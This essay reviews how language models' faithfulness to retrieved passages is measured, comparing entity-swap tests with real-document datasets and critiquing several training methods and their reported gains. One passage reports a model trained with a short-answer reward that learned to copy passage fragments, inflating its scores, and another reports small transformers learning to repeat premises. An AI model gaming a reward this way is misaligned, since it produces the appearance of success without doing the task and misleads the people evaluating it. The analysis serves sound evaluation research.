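A tester could find out whether the swap explains the gap between the two studies by using both kinds of passage for the same questions. For the Tesla question, the model's remembered answer is malaria and the real passage gives cholera, so the tester would replace "cholera" with "smallpox" to make the swapped version. The model, question, instruction and remembered answer would stay the same, and the remembered answer would contradict both passages. If the model gives its remembered answer on 2% of the real passages and 10% of the swapped ones, the swap accounts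 for the extra 8 points. If the rate is 2% on both, the gap came from something else. The swapped passage is false as well as edited, but a model that answered "malaria" has shown no sign of having learned the correct disease. The tester could also include questions for which the remembered answer is outdated, such as the former chief executive of Twitter, because the model may hold answers that were once true more firmly.

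All the models in Kortukov and colleagues' study date from 2023 or early 2024. Kochelka and colleagues tested 2026 models on a similar question, but used lists of facts instead of documents. False facts barely lowered faithfulness as measured by their preferred grader, but the facts were obscure, so this result is also weak evidence about firmly held beliefs.

### What a search engine returns

Kortukov and colleagues supplied one passage that always contained the answer, but real searches do not always return such a passage. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called DRUID from 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. For each claim, they collected the fact-checkers' summary and up to four extracts from pages found through Google and Bing, which produced 5,490 claim-evidence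 pairs.

Paid annotators then judged whether each piece of evidence was relevant and what it implied about the claim:

| Evidence | Number of pairs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refutes the claim | 1,760 | 32 |
| Supports the claim | 909 | 17 |
| Relevant but insufficient | 2,730 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | 91 | 2 |

Half the evidence in DRUID had no clear stance or too little information to settle the claim. The researchers compared DRUID with CounterFact, which consists of single template sentences, and ConflictQA, which Xie and colleagues built from written passages, after turning the items in both into claims with evidence. Every piece of evidence in these two datasets is supposed to settle its claim.

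The texts also differ in length and hedging. The average piece of evidence is 45 characters long in CounterFact, 570 in ConflictQA and 745 in DRUID. Hedging words such as "may" appear in almost none of the CounterFact evidence, 15% of the ConflictQA evidence and 37% of the DRUID evidence.

A conflict, in this comparison, occurs when the model calls a claim true without evidence and the evidence refutes it, or the other way round. For Llama 3.1 8B, Hagström and colleagues report conflicts in 97% of cases for CounterFact, 71% for ConflictQA and 58% for DRUID. But the first and third figures cover only supporting evidence and the second only refuting evidence. These are the rates for both:

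| Dataset | Conflict with supporting evidence (%) | Conflict with refuting evidence (%) | Both together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.4 | 2.6 | 50 |
| ConflictQA | 28.8 | 71.2 | 50 |
| DRUID | 58.1 | 7.1 | 24 |

The 50% rate results from the design of the two synthetic datasets. Each claim comes with one supporting and one refuting text, so a model that answers "true" or "false" must disagree with exactly one of them. Conflicts do seem rarer in retrieved documents. The combined rate for DRUID is about half as high, and it falls to about 12% if the total includes the insufficient and irrelevant evidence.

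Some of DRUID's conflicts may not involve memory. When given no evidence, Llama answered "false" for 80% of the pairs with a clear stance. Many claims that fact-checkers examine are false, so these answers may be sensible guesses about suspicious claims rather than recalled facts.

### Measuring how far evidence moves a model

An entity-swap test records only the final answer. Hagström and colleagues introduced a score called accumulated context usage (ACU), which measures how far the evidence moves the model's probabilities in the right direction. The model can answer True, False or None, where None means that it can't tell. Write P(t | C) for the probability of answer t given only the claim C, and P(t | C, E) for its probability once the model also has the evidence E. The change for each answer is

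ΔP(t) = [P(t | C, E) − P(t | C)] / [1 − P(t | C)] if the probability rises

ΔP(t) = [P(t | C, E) − P(t | C)] / P(t | C) if it falls

Dividing in this way expresses the change as a share of the largest change possible. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.75. The score for the item is

ACU = ⅓ Σ D(t) ΔP(t)

where the sum covers the three answers, and D(t) is +1 if the evidence should make that answer more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. The score runs from −1 to 1. A negative score means that the model moved away from the evidence, which Hagström and colleagues call context repulsion.

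For example, one claim is that the Danish Outdoor Council has its headquarters in Perth, but according to the evidence they are in Copenhagen. Llama's probability for False rose from 0.69 to 0.84, which is 48% of the possible rise. The probability for None fell from 0.17 to 0.15 (12% of the possible fall), and the probability for True fell from 0.14 to 0.01 (93%). All three changes are in the right direction, so the score is their average, (0.48 + 0.12 + 0.93)/3, or about 0.51.

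The published averages for each kind of evidence leave out the division by three. With it restored, they are:

| Dataset | Llama, supporting | Llama, refuting | Pythia 6.9B, supporting | Pythia 6.9B, refuting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| ConflictQA | 0.55 | −0.07 | 0.58 | −0.22 |
| DRUID | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

On ConflictQA, both models moved strongly towards supporting evidence and away from refuting evidence. Both patterns were weaker on DRUID, where Llama made more use of refuting evidence. Hagström and colleagues conclude that synthetic data exaggerates both how much models use their context and how often they move away from it.

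The first half of that conclusion depends on the prompt. With three worked examples, Llama's average score over all kinds of evidence was 0.28 on DRUID, 0.25 on CounterFact and 0.24 on ConflictQA. Without examples, it was 0.11 on DRUID and 0.19 on the other two. The researchers had chosen the prompts by their results on 390 DRUID items, which may have favoured DRUID. The question in Llama's best prompt also changed when evidence was added, from whether the claim was true or false to whether the evidence supported or refuted it. Some of the change in Llama's probabilities may therefore come from the change of question.

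### How synthetic text can mislead in both directions

Synthetic evidence can be unusually easy to follow. The claims in ConflictQA are answers that Llama 2-7B gave from memory, and much of the supporting evidence was written by a language model to back up the same answers. A model that accepts this evidence is mostly agreeing with an answer it would already have given from memory, in wording that is easy for it to follow. Entity swaps are also easy to follow, though less so, because the original passage was chosen for containing the answer and the substitute appears exactly where a reader would look for it. Half of DRUID's evidence does not present an answer this clearly.

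Following a document also includes recognising when it doesn't settle the question, and DRUID can test this. On 2,045 pairs with insufficient evidence, Llama answered None for 60% and Pythia for only about 1%. An ordinary entity-swap test would not detect this difference.

Synthetic evidence can also be unusually easy to resist, sometimes with good reason. One ConflictQA claim says that Canada's women's national field hockey team plays field hockey. The evidence meant to refute it says that the team "plays football as well". A careful reader would still call the claim true, but the ACU score would count that as resistance to the evidence. Like swapped passages that still support the old answer, such items don't contradict the original answer, so they make models seem more resistant to evidence than they are.

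The two effects don't cancel out predictably. A model might score higher on swapped passages than on real ones because the answer is easy to find, or lower because the text is strange. A tester can't easily correct for this by matching one feature of real documents. In DRUID, no single feature, such as length or similarity to the claim, had more than a modest correlation with the ACU score. The source of the evidence had a somewhat stronger correlation, and both models made more use of refuting evidence if it came from a fact-checking site. Hagström and colleagues suggest that such articles are more direct and assertive.

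### Documents that contradict each other

Some conflicts occur naturally because two documents disagree. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) contains 253 cases drawn from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. In one, a passage says that three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, while another says two. About a third of the cases require some reasoning. For example, one passage may give the number of shipwreck survivors, and the other only the numbers aboard and killed.

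People graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions. Given one of the two passages, the models answered in line with it 83–98% of the time. GPT-4 scored 97.6% with the first passage and 87.8% with the second, and Hou and colleagues describe it as "stubborn" because it often relied on its own knowledge. Judging by the percentages, only 41 items counted here, so GPT-4's score with the second passage was two items below the best score with that passage.

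Models given both passages were supposed to report the disagreement without taking sides, but they did so in only 2–10% of cases. Telling the models to take account of contradictions raised Llama-3-70B's rate from 10.4% to 43.8%, but GPT-4's only from 6.3% to 10.4%. When asked directly whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 found and explained the contradiction about 88% of the time. But in more than half of the cases where the researchers had removed the contradiction, it failed to recognise that the passages agreed.

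*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) uses people and things that share a name. Its dataset, WhoQA, has 5,152 questions, such as "What is George Washington's occupation?" The passages for that question may describe the American president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. They contain no falsified facts, and each gives a correct answer about a different man.

| Model | One passage (%) | All passages (%) | All passages, with a warning and examples (%) |
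|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 91.8 | 12.7 | 34.4 |

The first column is the most relevant to entity swaps. A passage about the trombonist contradicts what most models would say about George Washington, yet all eleven models in the study answered from the single passage at least 91.8% of the time. Many of the names in the test don't belong to anyone famous, so this figure doesn't show how often a model followed the passage when it contradicted a strong memory.

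The other two columns measure something else, because a response counted as correct only if it included every man's occupation. A model failed if it faithfully reported only one passage or asked which George Washington the user meant. Of the reviewed GPT-3.5 responses that contained none of the answers, 99% declined to answer, often by pointing out that several people had the same name, which is a sensible reply to an ambiguous question.

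WikiContradict and WhoQA mainly test whether a model reports both answers when its documents conflict, and the models they tested are from 2024 or earlier. A low score on either doesn't mean that a model relies on its memory over its documents.

### What real documents cost

With an entity swap, the tester knows exactly what changed. With real documents, the passage that contradicts a model's memory may also be longer, vaguer or harder than the one that agrees with it. For this reason, Hagström and colleagues could report only correlations, and they note that a causal analysis would have to account for many features that vary together.

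Real documents can also contain shortcuts. In DRUID, 41% of the evidence comes from fact-checking sites, and about half was published after the claim. Some of it states a verdict outright, and 9% contains the word "False". A model could do well on such evidence by copying the verdict without following the argument.

The right answers are less certain too. DRUID's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pham and colleagues dropped 440 of 5,592 questions after people checked the automatically chosen passages. Of the 261 Wikipedia tags that Hou and colleagues examined, only 130 marked a genuine contradiction, and annotating a tag took about 30 minutes on average. If that average covers only the valid tags, the 253 items took about 65 hours, or roughly 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues' edits usually took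 one to three minutes each.

Finally, the model may have been trained on the document. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, and it supplied the passages for WikiContradict and WhoQA. Without any passage, the models in Hou and colleagues' study gave at least one of the two conflicting answers 38–60% of the time. Keeping only questions that a model gets wrong without the passage doesn't fully solve the problem. A model that answers "malaria" unaided may still have been trained on the sentence about cholera, and the passage may trigger recall of it, so the correct answer would come partly from memory. A false substitute makes this much less likely, since the training text probably doesn't include a claim that Tesla contracted smallpox.

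Documents written after a model's training cutoff avoid the problem, but they soon become training data for newer models. A tester who wants both control and realism can keep a set of swapped passages and add a smaller set of recent documents, with people checking the answers. The two scores should stay separate, because a model can do well on one set and badly on the other.

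## Judging claims that a method makes models more faithful

Papers that propose a way to make models more faithful usually support it with a higher score on swapped or otherwise falsified passages. That score is weak evidence if the method also trained the model on such passages. The right answer in training is then a name that appears in the passage and differs from the model's memorized answer, so the model can be rewarded just for copying such names. The same copying will raise its score on new swaps, even if its reading comprehension has not improved.

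### The strongest case for training on swaps

Longpre and colleagues used swapped items to train their T5 reader as well as to test it. On the Natural Questions training items, the memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The results on unedited passages are more persuasive, because those passages contain no out-of-place entities. Exact match rose by 7.1 points on questions whose answers had not appeared in training, and by 4.4 points on NewsQA, which the reader had never trained on.

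The training reduced exact match on unedited versions of the training items from 70.9% to 64.9%. The published table lists the drop as 5.0 points, so one of the three numbers must be wrong. The reader had probably answered some of these questions from memory and could no longer do so. An operator who wants answers from documents might accept that loss.

The gains on unedited passages show that the reader found the answer more often, but not how. On questions with unseen answers, the memorization ratio was only 1.5% before the change, so relying less on memory can't explain much of the 7.1-point gain. The reader may have learned to read better. It may also have learned that the passage always contains the answer, which would equally help a model that just copies from the passage.

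The gain on NewsQA may also have a simpler explanation. The program can only swap an answer that the passage contains, whereas the reader's ordinary training passages came from a search engine and often lacked the answer. Adding swapped items therefore probably raised the share of training passages that contained the answer, and readers trained on better search results rely less on memory even without swaps. To separate the two effects, a tester could train a second reader with the same number of extra, unedited passages that contain the answer. If it gains as much on NewsQA, the false names did not contribute to the improvement.

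### When a model learns to repeat the premise

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found a model learning to copy. Their questions combine a false premise with a fact that the model has to remember. The table shows an example of each of the three kinds of question, with the answers from a model that repeats the new place from the premise and from one that ignores the premise.

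| Question | Right answer | Copier | Recaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris? | Spanish | Spain | French |
| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | Italy | France |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Canada | France |

An ordinary entity-swap item is like the Italian question, which the copier gets right. The other two questions expose it.

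Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, so that no earlier training could affect the result. They generated a random network of invented entities and relations. They trained each model on every link in the network and on some of the facts that follow from two links, until the model could work out two-link facts it had never seen. Then they fine-tuned it on questions with false premises, a third of each kind, using a fifth of the entities as starting points.

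The model quickly learned to repeat the entity in the premise, which gave it high accuracy on questions like the Italian one. It never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, although these made up a third of its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning in general didn't cause this failure, because the model reached 100% when the researchers instead taught it to write out its intermediate steps, with no false premises.

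When the researchers mixed the false premises into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy on even the worst of the three kinds approached 100%. So small transformers can learn when a premise applies. The usual approach, a short round of extra training on a finished model, may be a poor way to teach faithfulness.

The same paper tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning.

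| The premise | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with what the model knows | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Near 50% | Only slightly better |
| Is irrelevant | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 | Better than before |

Fine-tuning GPT-4o did not produce the copying seen in the small models. It improved GPT-4o's handling of irrelevant premises, although fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B worse at them. The near-50% scores need some caution because a careful person could answer at least one of the questions either way. Its premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The experiment with small transformers is better evidence about copying, but it shows only that fine-tuning can teach this shortcut, not that it usually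 does.

### Four recent methods

*Context-DPO* trains a model to prefer responses that follow a false passage over responses that stick to what the model learned in training. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CANOE, which uses reinforcement learning to favour the higher-reward answers among several the model produces. *FaithfulRAG* involves no training. The model writes down claims about the question from memory, finds the parts of the passage closest to those claims, and reasons about any differences before it answers. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CopyPasteLLM, a model trained to prefer responses that quote the passage at length.

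| Method | Trained on | Tested on | One reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Context-DPO* | False passages from ConFiQA | ConFiQA, swapped Natural Questions, instructions that change a fact, questions without a passage | Llama-3-8B gave the substitute in 98.4% of responses to swapped questions, up from 60.7% |
| CANOE (Si and colleagues) | 10,000 generated items, some with false passages | 11 datasets, including swaps, real search results and summaries | Llama-3-8B's accuracy on swapped questions rose from 45.2% to 73.4% |
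| *FaithfulRAG* | Nothing | Four datasets, mostly with conflicts, and two sets of unaltered passages | Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on FaithEval's false passages rose from 63.3% to 79.8% |
| CopyPasteLLM (Long and colleagues) | 365 items, 241 of them from FaithEval | The rest of FaithEval, ConFiQA, medical questions | Accuracy on FaithEval of 92.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, against 68.1% for the best rival tested |

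The headline figures are hard to compare, partly because some are relative. *Context-DPO* reports average improvements on ConFiQA ranging from 35% for Llama2-7B to 280% for Qwen2-7B, which are gains of about 18 and 45 percentage points. Qwen2-7B originally gave the passage's answer only 10% of the time on the hardest part of the test, so a rise to 54.9% counts as an improvement of nearly 450%.

A prompt can also achieve much of what training does. On the swapped Natural Questions, *Context-DPO* tested untrained models with the prompt that combines an instruction with the "in Bob's opinion" wording. With this prompt, Llama-3-8B gave the substitute in 87.4% of its responses, a gain of 27 points, compared with 38 from training. For the other three models, the prompt achieved 71% to 85% of the gain from training. On ConFiQA, however, the same prompt made Llama-3-8B slightly worse, while training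 nearly doubled its score on single-fact questions. Training did more than the prompt, but a paper that compares a trained model only with an untrained model given a bare prompt will exaggerate the effect of training.

CANOE shows how a faithfulness score can rise through copying. Si and colleagues at first rewarded the model only for matching the right short answer, and it began to copy pieces of the passage as its whole response, even when asked for a summary or a detailed explanation. Its average accuracy on the short-answer tests rose from 51.9% to 66.6%, but GPT-4o's rating of its longer responses fell from 64.3 to 23.5. Si and colleagues did not report the automatic faithfulness score for those longer responses because copying had made it meaningless. If they had tested only short answers, as an entity-swap test does, the copying model would have appeared to be an improvement.

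They fixed this by having the model write a long answer as well as a short one. A program then gave the model the long answer in place of the passage, and rewarded the long answer if the model could still reach the right short answer from it. A format reward encouraged the expected structure. With these changes, accuracy on the short-answer tests reached 73.1%, and the rating of longer responses rose to 79.7. The new reward makes bare copying less useful, though a copied name in a fluent sentence would still earn it.

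CANOE's gains on real material were smaller than those on false passages. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose by 28.2 points on swapped Natural Questions but by 6.9 on questions with real search results. On the true passages in ConFiQA, exact match rose by 71.3 points, but accuracy, which only requires a response to contain the answer, rose by 25.6. Much of the exact-match gain must therefore come from learning to answer in a few words. GPT-4o beat the 8-billion-parameter version of CANOE on real search results and on all three long-answer tasks. Its low scores on false passages put it behind on average, and the paper says that CANOE outperforms it overall.

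### Fewer remembered answers, more wrong ones

*FaithfulRAG* gives the clearest evidence that a method can reduce a model's reliance on memory while making it worse at reading the passage. The paper separates the errors models made on passages that contradicted their memory into overconfidence errors, where the model keeps its remembered answer, and mismatch errors, where it abandons that answer but takes the wrong one from the passage.

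They compared an ordinary model with two existing approaches. One changes the prompt, and the other changes decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into words, to favour words that the passage makes more likely.

| Dataset | Error | Ordinary model (%) | Changed prompt (%) | Changed decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Overconfidence | 13.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| MuSiQue | Mismatch | 5.2 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
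| SQuAD | Overconfidence | 16.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| SQuAD | Mismatch | 7.1 | 14.1 | 16.4 |

With changed decoding, the combined rate of overconfidence and mismatch errors rose from 18.8% to 21.6% on MuSiQue and from 23.5% to 25.4% on SQuAD. The memorization ratio would still improve, because it doesn't count mismatches. Across both approaches and datasets, overconfidence errors fell by an average of 6.4 points and mismatch errors rose by an average of 6.7. (The paper's summary swaps these two averages.) A model would show this pattern if a method made it rely more on the passage without helping it choose among the names there.

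FaithfulRAG reduced overconfidence errors by 6.8 points and mismatch errors by 1.6. It also raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on unaltered passages, which agreed with the model's memory, from 84.0% to 85.3% on MuSiQue and from 95.2% to 96.6% on SQuAD, while most of the rival methods lowered it. These differences are small, but any sizeable loss would have shown up.

### The case for copying on purpose

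Long and colleagues argue that copying is a sound way to be faithful. Quoting preserves the wording of a passage that a model might distort by rephrasing, and it gives the user something to check. This is an advantage in medicine, where a patient or doctor may not be able to spot a subtle change.

They measure copying by matching the response against the passage and marking every fragment that the two have in common. For a response A with copied fragments f,

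coverage = (1/|A|) Σ |f|

density = (1/|A|) Σ |f|²

where |A| and |f| are lengths in tokens. Suppose a response of ten tokens contains copied fragments of five and three tokens. Its coverage is 8/10, or 0.8, and its density is (25 + 9)/10, or 3.4. Eight separately copied words would give the same coverage but a density of only 0.8.

When six models answered 839 questions, the models that copied more made fewer unfaithful statements. This finding motivated the method, although a correlation across six models doesn't establish that copying caused the difference. Long and colleagues suggest that once a model has copied one word from a passage, attention heads that continue repeated sequences make it more likely to copy the next word too, and so less likely to use remembered facts. Restricting a response to the passage's vocabulary should have a similar effect.

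Neither mechanism helps a model choose where to start copying. "Taiwan" and "the United States" are both in the World War I passage, and a model can quote either one exactly. Long and colleagues recognise a version of this problem and distinguish rational copying from blind copying. A comparison of two methods shows that more copying isn't always better. CoCoLex, a rival method that favours copied text during decoding, had a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50 with Llama-3-8B, but included the expected answer in only 17.9% of its FaithEval responses. CopyPasteLLM copied less, with a coverage of 0.84 and a density of 10.5, and included the answer in 37.2%. Both percentages are low because FaithEval's long reference answers make exact matches rare.

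To build the training data, Long and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 answer each question in six ways, three of them designed to quote heavily. They filtered the responses for faithfulness, relevance and fluency, and had a model pick the best. When the right answer was known, they added it to the end of the best response and added wrong answers to the other responses that quoted heavily. Each of the 365 items yielded about five pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

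Leaving out the heavily quoting responses lowered the trained model's scores on ConFiQA, as the argument for copying predicts. But leaving out the added answers often lowered accuracy almost to the untrained model's level. Much of the effect therefore came from training the model to commit to the passage's answer, not from the quotations alone.

The choice of training items also inflates CopyPasteLLM's lead on FaithEval. Two-thirds of its training items came from that benchmark, while the rival methods had not trained on it at all. The test used only the 759 FaithEval items left out of training, but CopyPasteLLM had still practiced on others from the same benchmark. With Llama-3-8B, it led the best rival on FaithEval by 12.6 points. On ConFiQA, which it had not trained on, it led by 5 to 9 points over the best rival that had not trained on ConFiQA. The largest reported lead on FaithEval,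 24.5 points with Llama-3.1-8B, came from a comparison with only two other methods. *FaithfulRAG* reports 79.8% for the same model on the full benchmark, which would cut the lead to about 13 points if the two papers scored responses the same way.

Long and colleagues report a FaithEval score of 80.2% for Llama-3-8B trained with Context-DPO, while Si and colleagues report 37.5%, which is below their score for the model without that training. Differences in prompts, answer formats or retraining could all contribute. The 43-point gap, for nominally the same method on the same benchmark, is larger than any of the disputed gains, so readers shouldn't compare scores from different papers.

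CopyPasteLLM also raised accuracy with true passages, from 90.3% to 95.7% averaged over three models and several datasets. But Long and colleagues conclude from the models' internal activations that training weakened the influence of memory and left the processing of the passage largely unchanged. If so, training made the models rely more on passages without making them better at reading them. On ConFiQA the models could also choose "unknown", so part of the gain may come from choosing it less often. That would raise accuracy when the passage contains an answer and lower it when it doesn't.

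The main experiments don't cover the second case. Long and colleagues say that their method assumes a passage with enough information and may work less well otherwise. Results on medical abstracts are consistent with this. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 76.8% to 84.6% on questions where experts had readily agreed about the answer, but fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on those where they had first disagreed.

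### What comparisons across methods found

Authors usually choose tests that suit their own method, so comparisons by other researchers carry more weight. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on 11 models, though not every method on every model. The methods included fine-tuning, better prompts, changes to decoding, and interventions on attention heads. Each model received relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages from CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID. The researchers created the conflicting Natural Questions passages by swapping entities.

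Hagström and colleagues gave a response to a relevant or conflicting passage a score of 1 if it matched the answer that the passage supported. With an irrelevant passage, the response scored 1 if it matched what the model had answered without any passage. A method that always pushes a model towards the text will therefore gain on conflicting passages and lose on irrelevant ones. Most methods struggled to do well on all three types of passage, and many did better on simple synthetic data than on realistic data. Only 0.4% of the test items in DRUID, the most realistic dataset, had irrelevant passages, so it tests this trade-off less well.

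Some results favoured training. Fine-tuning on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant, empty and conflicting contexts brought Qwen2.5-7B up to the level of the unmodified 32-billion-parameter version on Natural Questions. Larger unmodified models also tended to do better on Natural Questions and DRUID with every type of passage. *Context-DPO* reported that faithfulness tends to fall as models grow, so the effect of model size seems to depend on the test. CUB doesn't include any of the four methods above, so its warning about synthetic data is a reason to retest them rather than evidence that they fail.

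A rise in accuracy can also mislead when it comes from nearly random changes. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) studied methods that insert text into a passage before the model answers. The insertions were blank space, a repeated sentence, a paraphrase, or an explanation written by the same model or a stronger one. These methods involve no training or swaps, but the researchers' way of checking a gain would suit any faithfulness method.

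They start from the change in accuracy:

new accuracy = old accuracy + corrected answers − broken answers

OLMo-1B answered 21.2% of a set of medical questions correctly. Inserting blank space, which adds no medical information, raised this to 24.7%, as 18.8% of answers changed from wrong to right and 15.3% from right to wrong. A model that is usually wrong has more wrong answers than right ones to change, so arbitrary changes can raise its score, and the same rise will appear every time someone repeats the experiment.

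To detect this, Yu and colleagues calculate a margin for each question:

m = log p(correct answer) − log p(most likely wrong answer)

The model is right when its margin m is positive. If an insertion changes the margin by Δ, the test replaces m + Δ with m + σΔ, where σ is +1 or −1 at random. This keeps the size of every change but randomizes its direction. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the number of corrections and breakages to expect from undirected changes. A method passes if it corrects more answers than the upper end of the range covering 95% of the repetitions, without also breaking more.

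Explanations from a stronger model passed in only 8 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, while repeated sentences and blank space each passed in 4. The test is strict and can fail a method that corrects more answers than it breaks. With Gemma-4B, the stronger model's explanations changed 14.1% of medical answers from wrong to right and 4.7% from right to wrong, a net gain of 9.3 points after rounding. They failed because the share of broken answers exceeded the expected range. An operator might still want the net gain, but should also know how many correct answers became wrong.

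Methods for making models more factual can also make them less faithful to context. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (ICLR 2025) found that such methods can reduce context faithfulness by up to 69.7%. Developers who combine a factuality method with a faithfulness method therefore have to test the two together, because separate results don't show their combined effect.

### A test plan for a new method

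A fair test compares the new method with the original model under the same clear instruction to answer only from the passage. If the method involves training on false passages, a third model should have the same amount of training on unedited passages that contain the answer. The plan then has five parts:

1. **Held-out swaps.** Use a different question set, different kinds of fact and, if possible, a different editing program from those used in training. Setting aside some items from the same generator is not enough, because they share its habits and faults.
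2. **Matched groups.** Use four-item groups like the World War I example, and report group consistency along with the score for each kind of item.
3. **Real documents.** Choose recent, unedited documents that correct something the model gets wrong unaided.
4. **Passages without conflict.** Use true passages that agree with the model's memory, to see whether the method damages ordinary reading.
5. **Questions without a passage.** Check whether the model can still recall what it knew. *Context-DPO* did this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found changes of about two points at most.

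Suppose two methods produce these invented results, all percentages of right answers except in the second row, which shows the share of groups with every item right:

| Part | Original model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out swaps | 70 | 96 | 86 |
| Matched groups | 40 | 12 | 63 |
| Real documents | 76 | 77 | 84 |
| Passages without conflict | 92 | 92 | 94 |
| Questions without a passage | 55 | 54 | 54 |

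Method A clearly improved swap scores more than Method B did, but its scores fell on the matched groups, which suggests that it taught the model to copy. The scores for each kind of item would confirm this if the model failed mainly on the other-name question and the passage without an answer. The unchanged scores in the last two rows are consistent with copying, because a model that copies can still do well on passages that contain the answer and can still answer from memory when there is no passage. Method B improved swap scores less, but it also improved scores on matched groups and real documents, which is what better reading would produce.

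For each row, the tester should also report how many answers the method corrected and how many it broke. Method B's eight extra points on real documents could come from correcting 10% of answers and breaking 2%, or from correcting 20% and breaking 12%. The score is the same, but an operator replacing a working system would face far more new errors in the second case.
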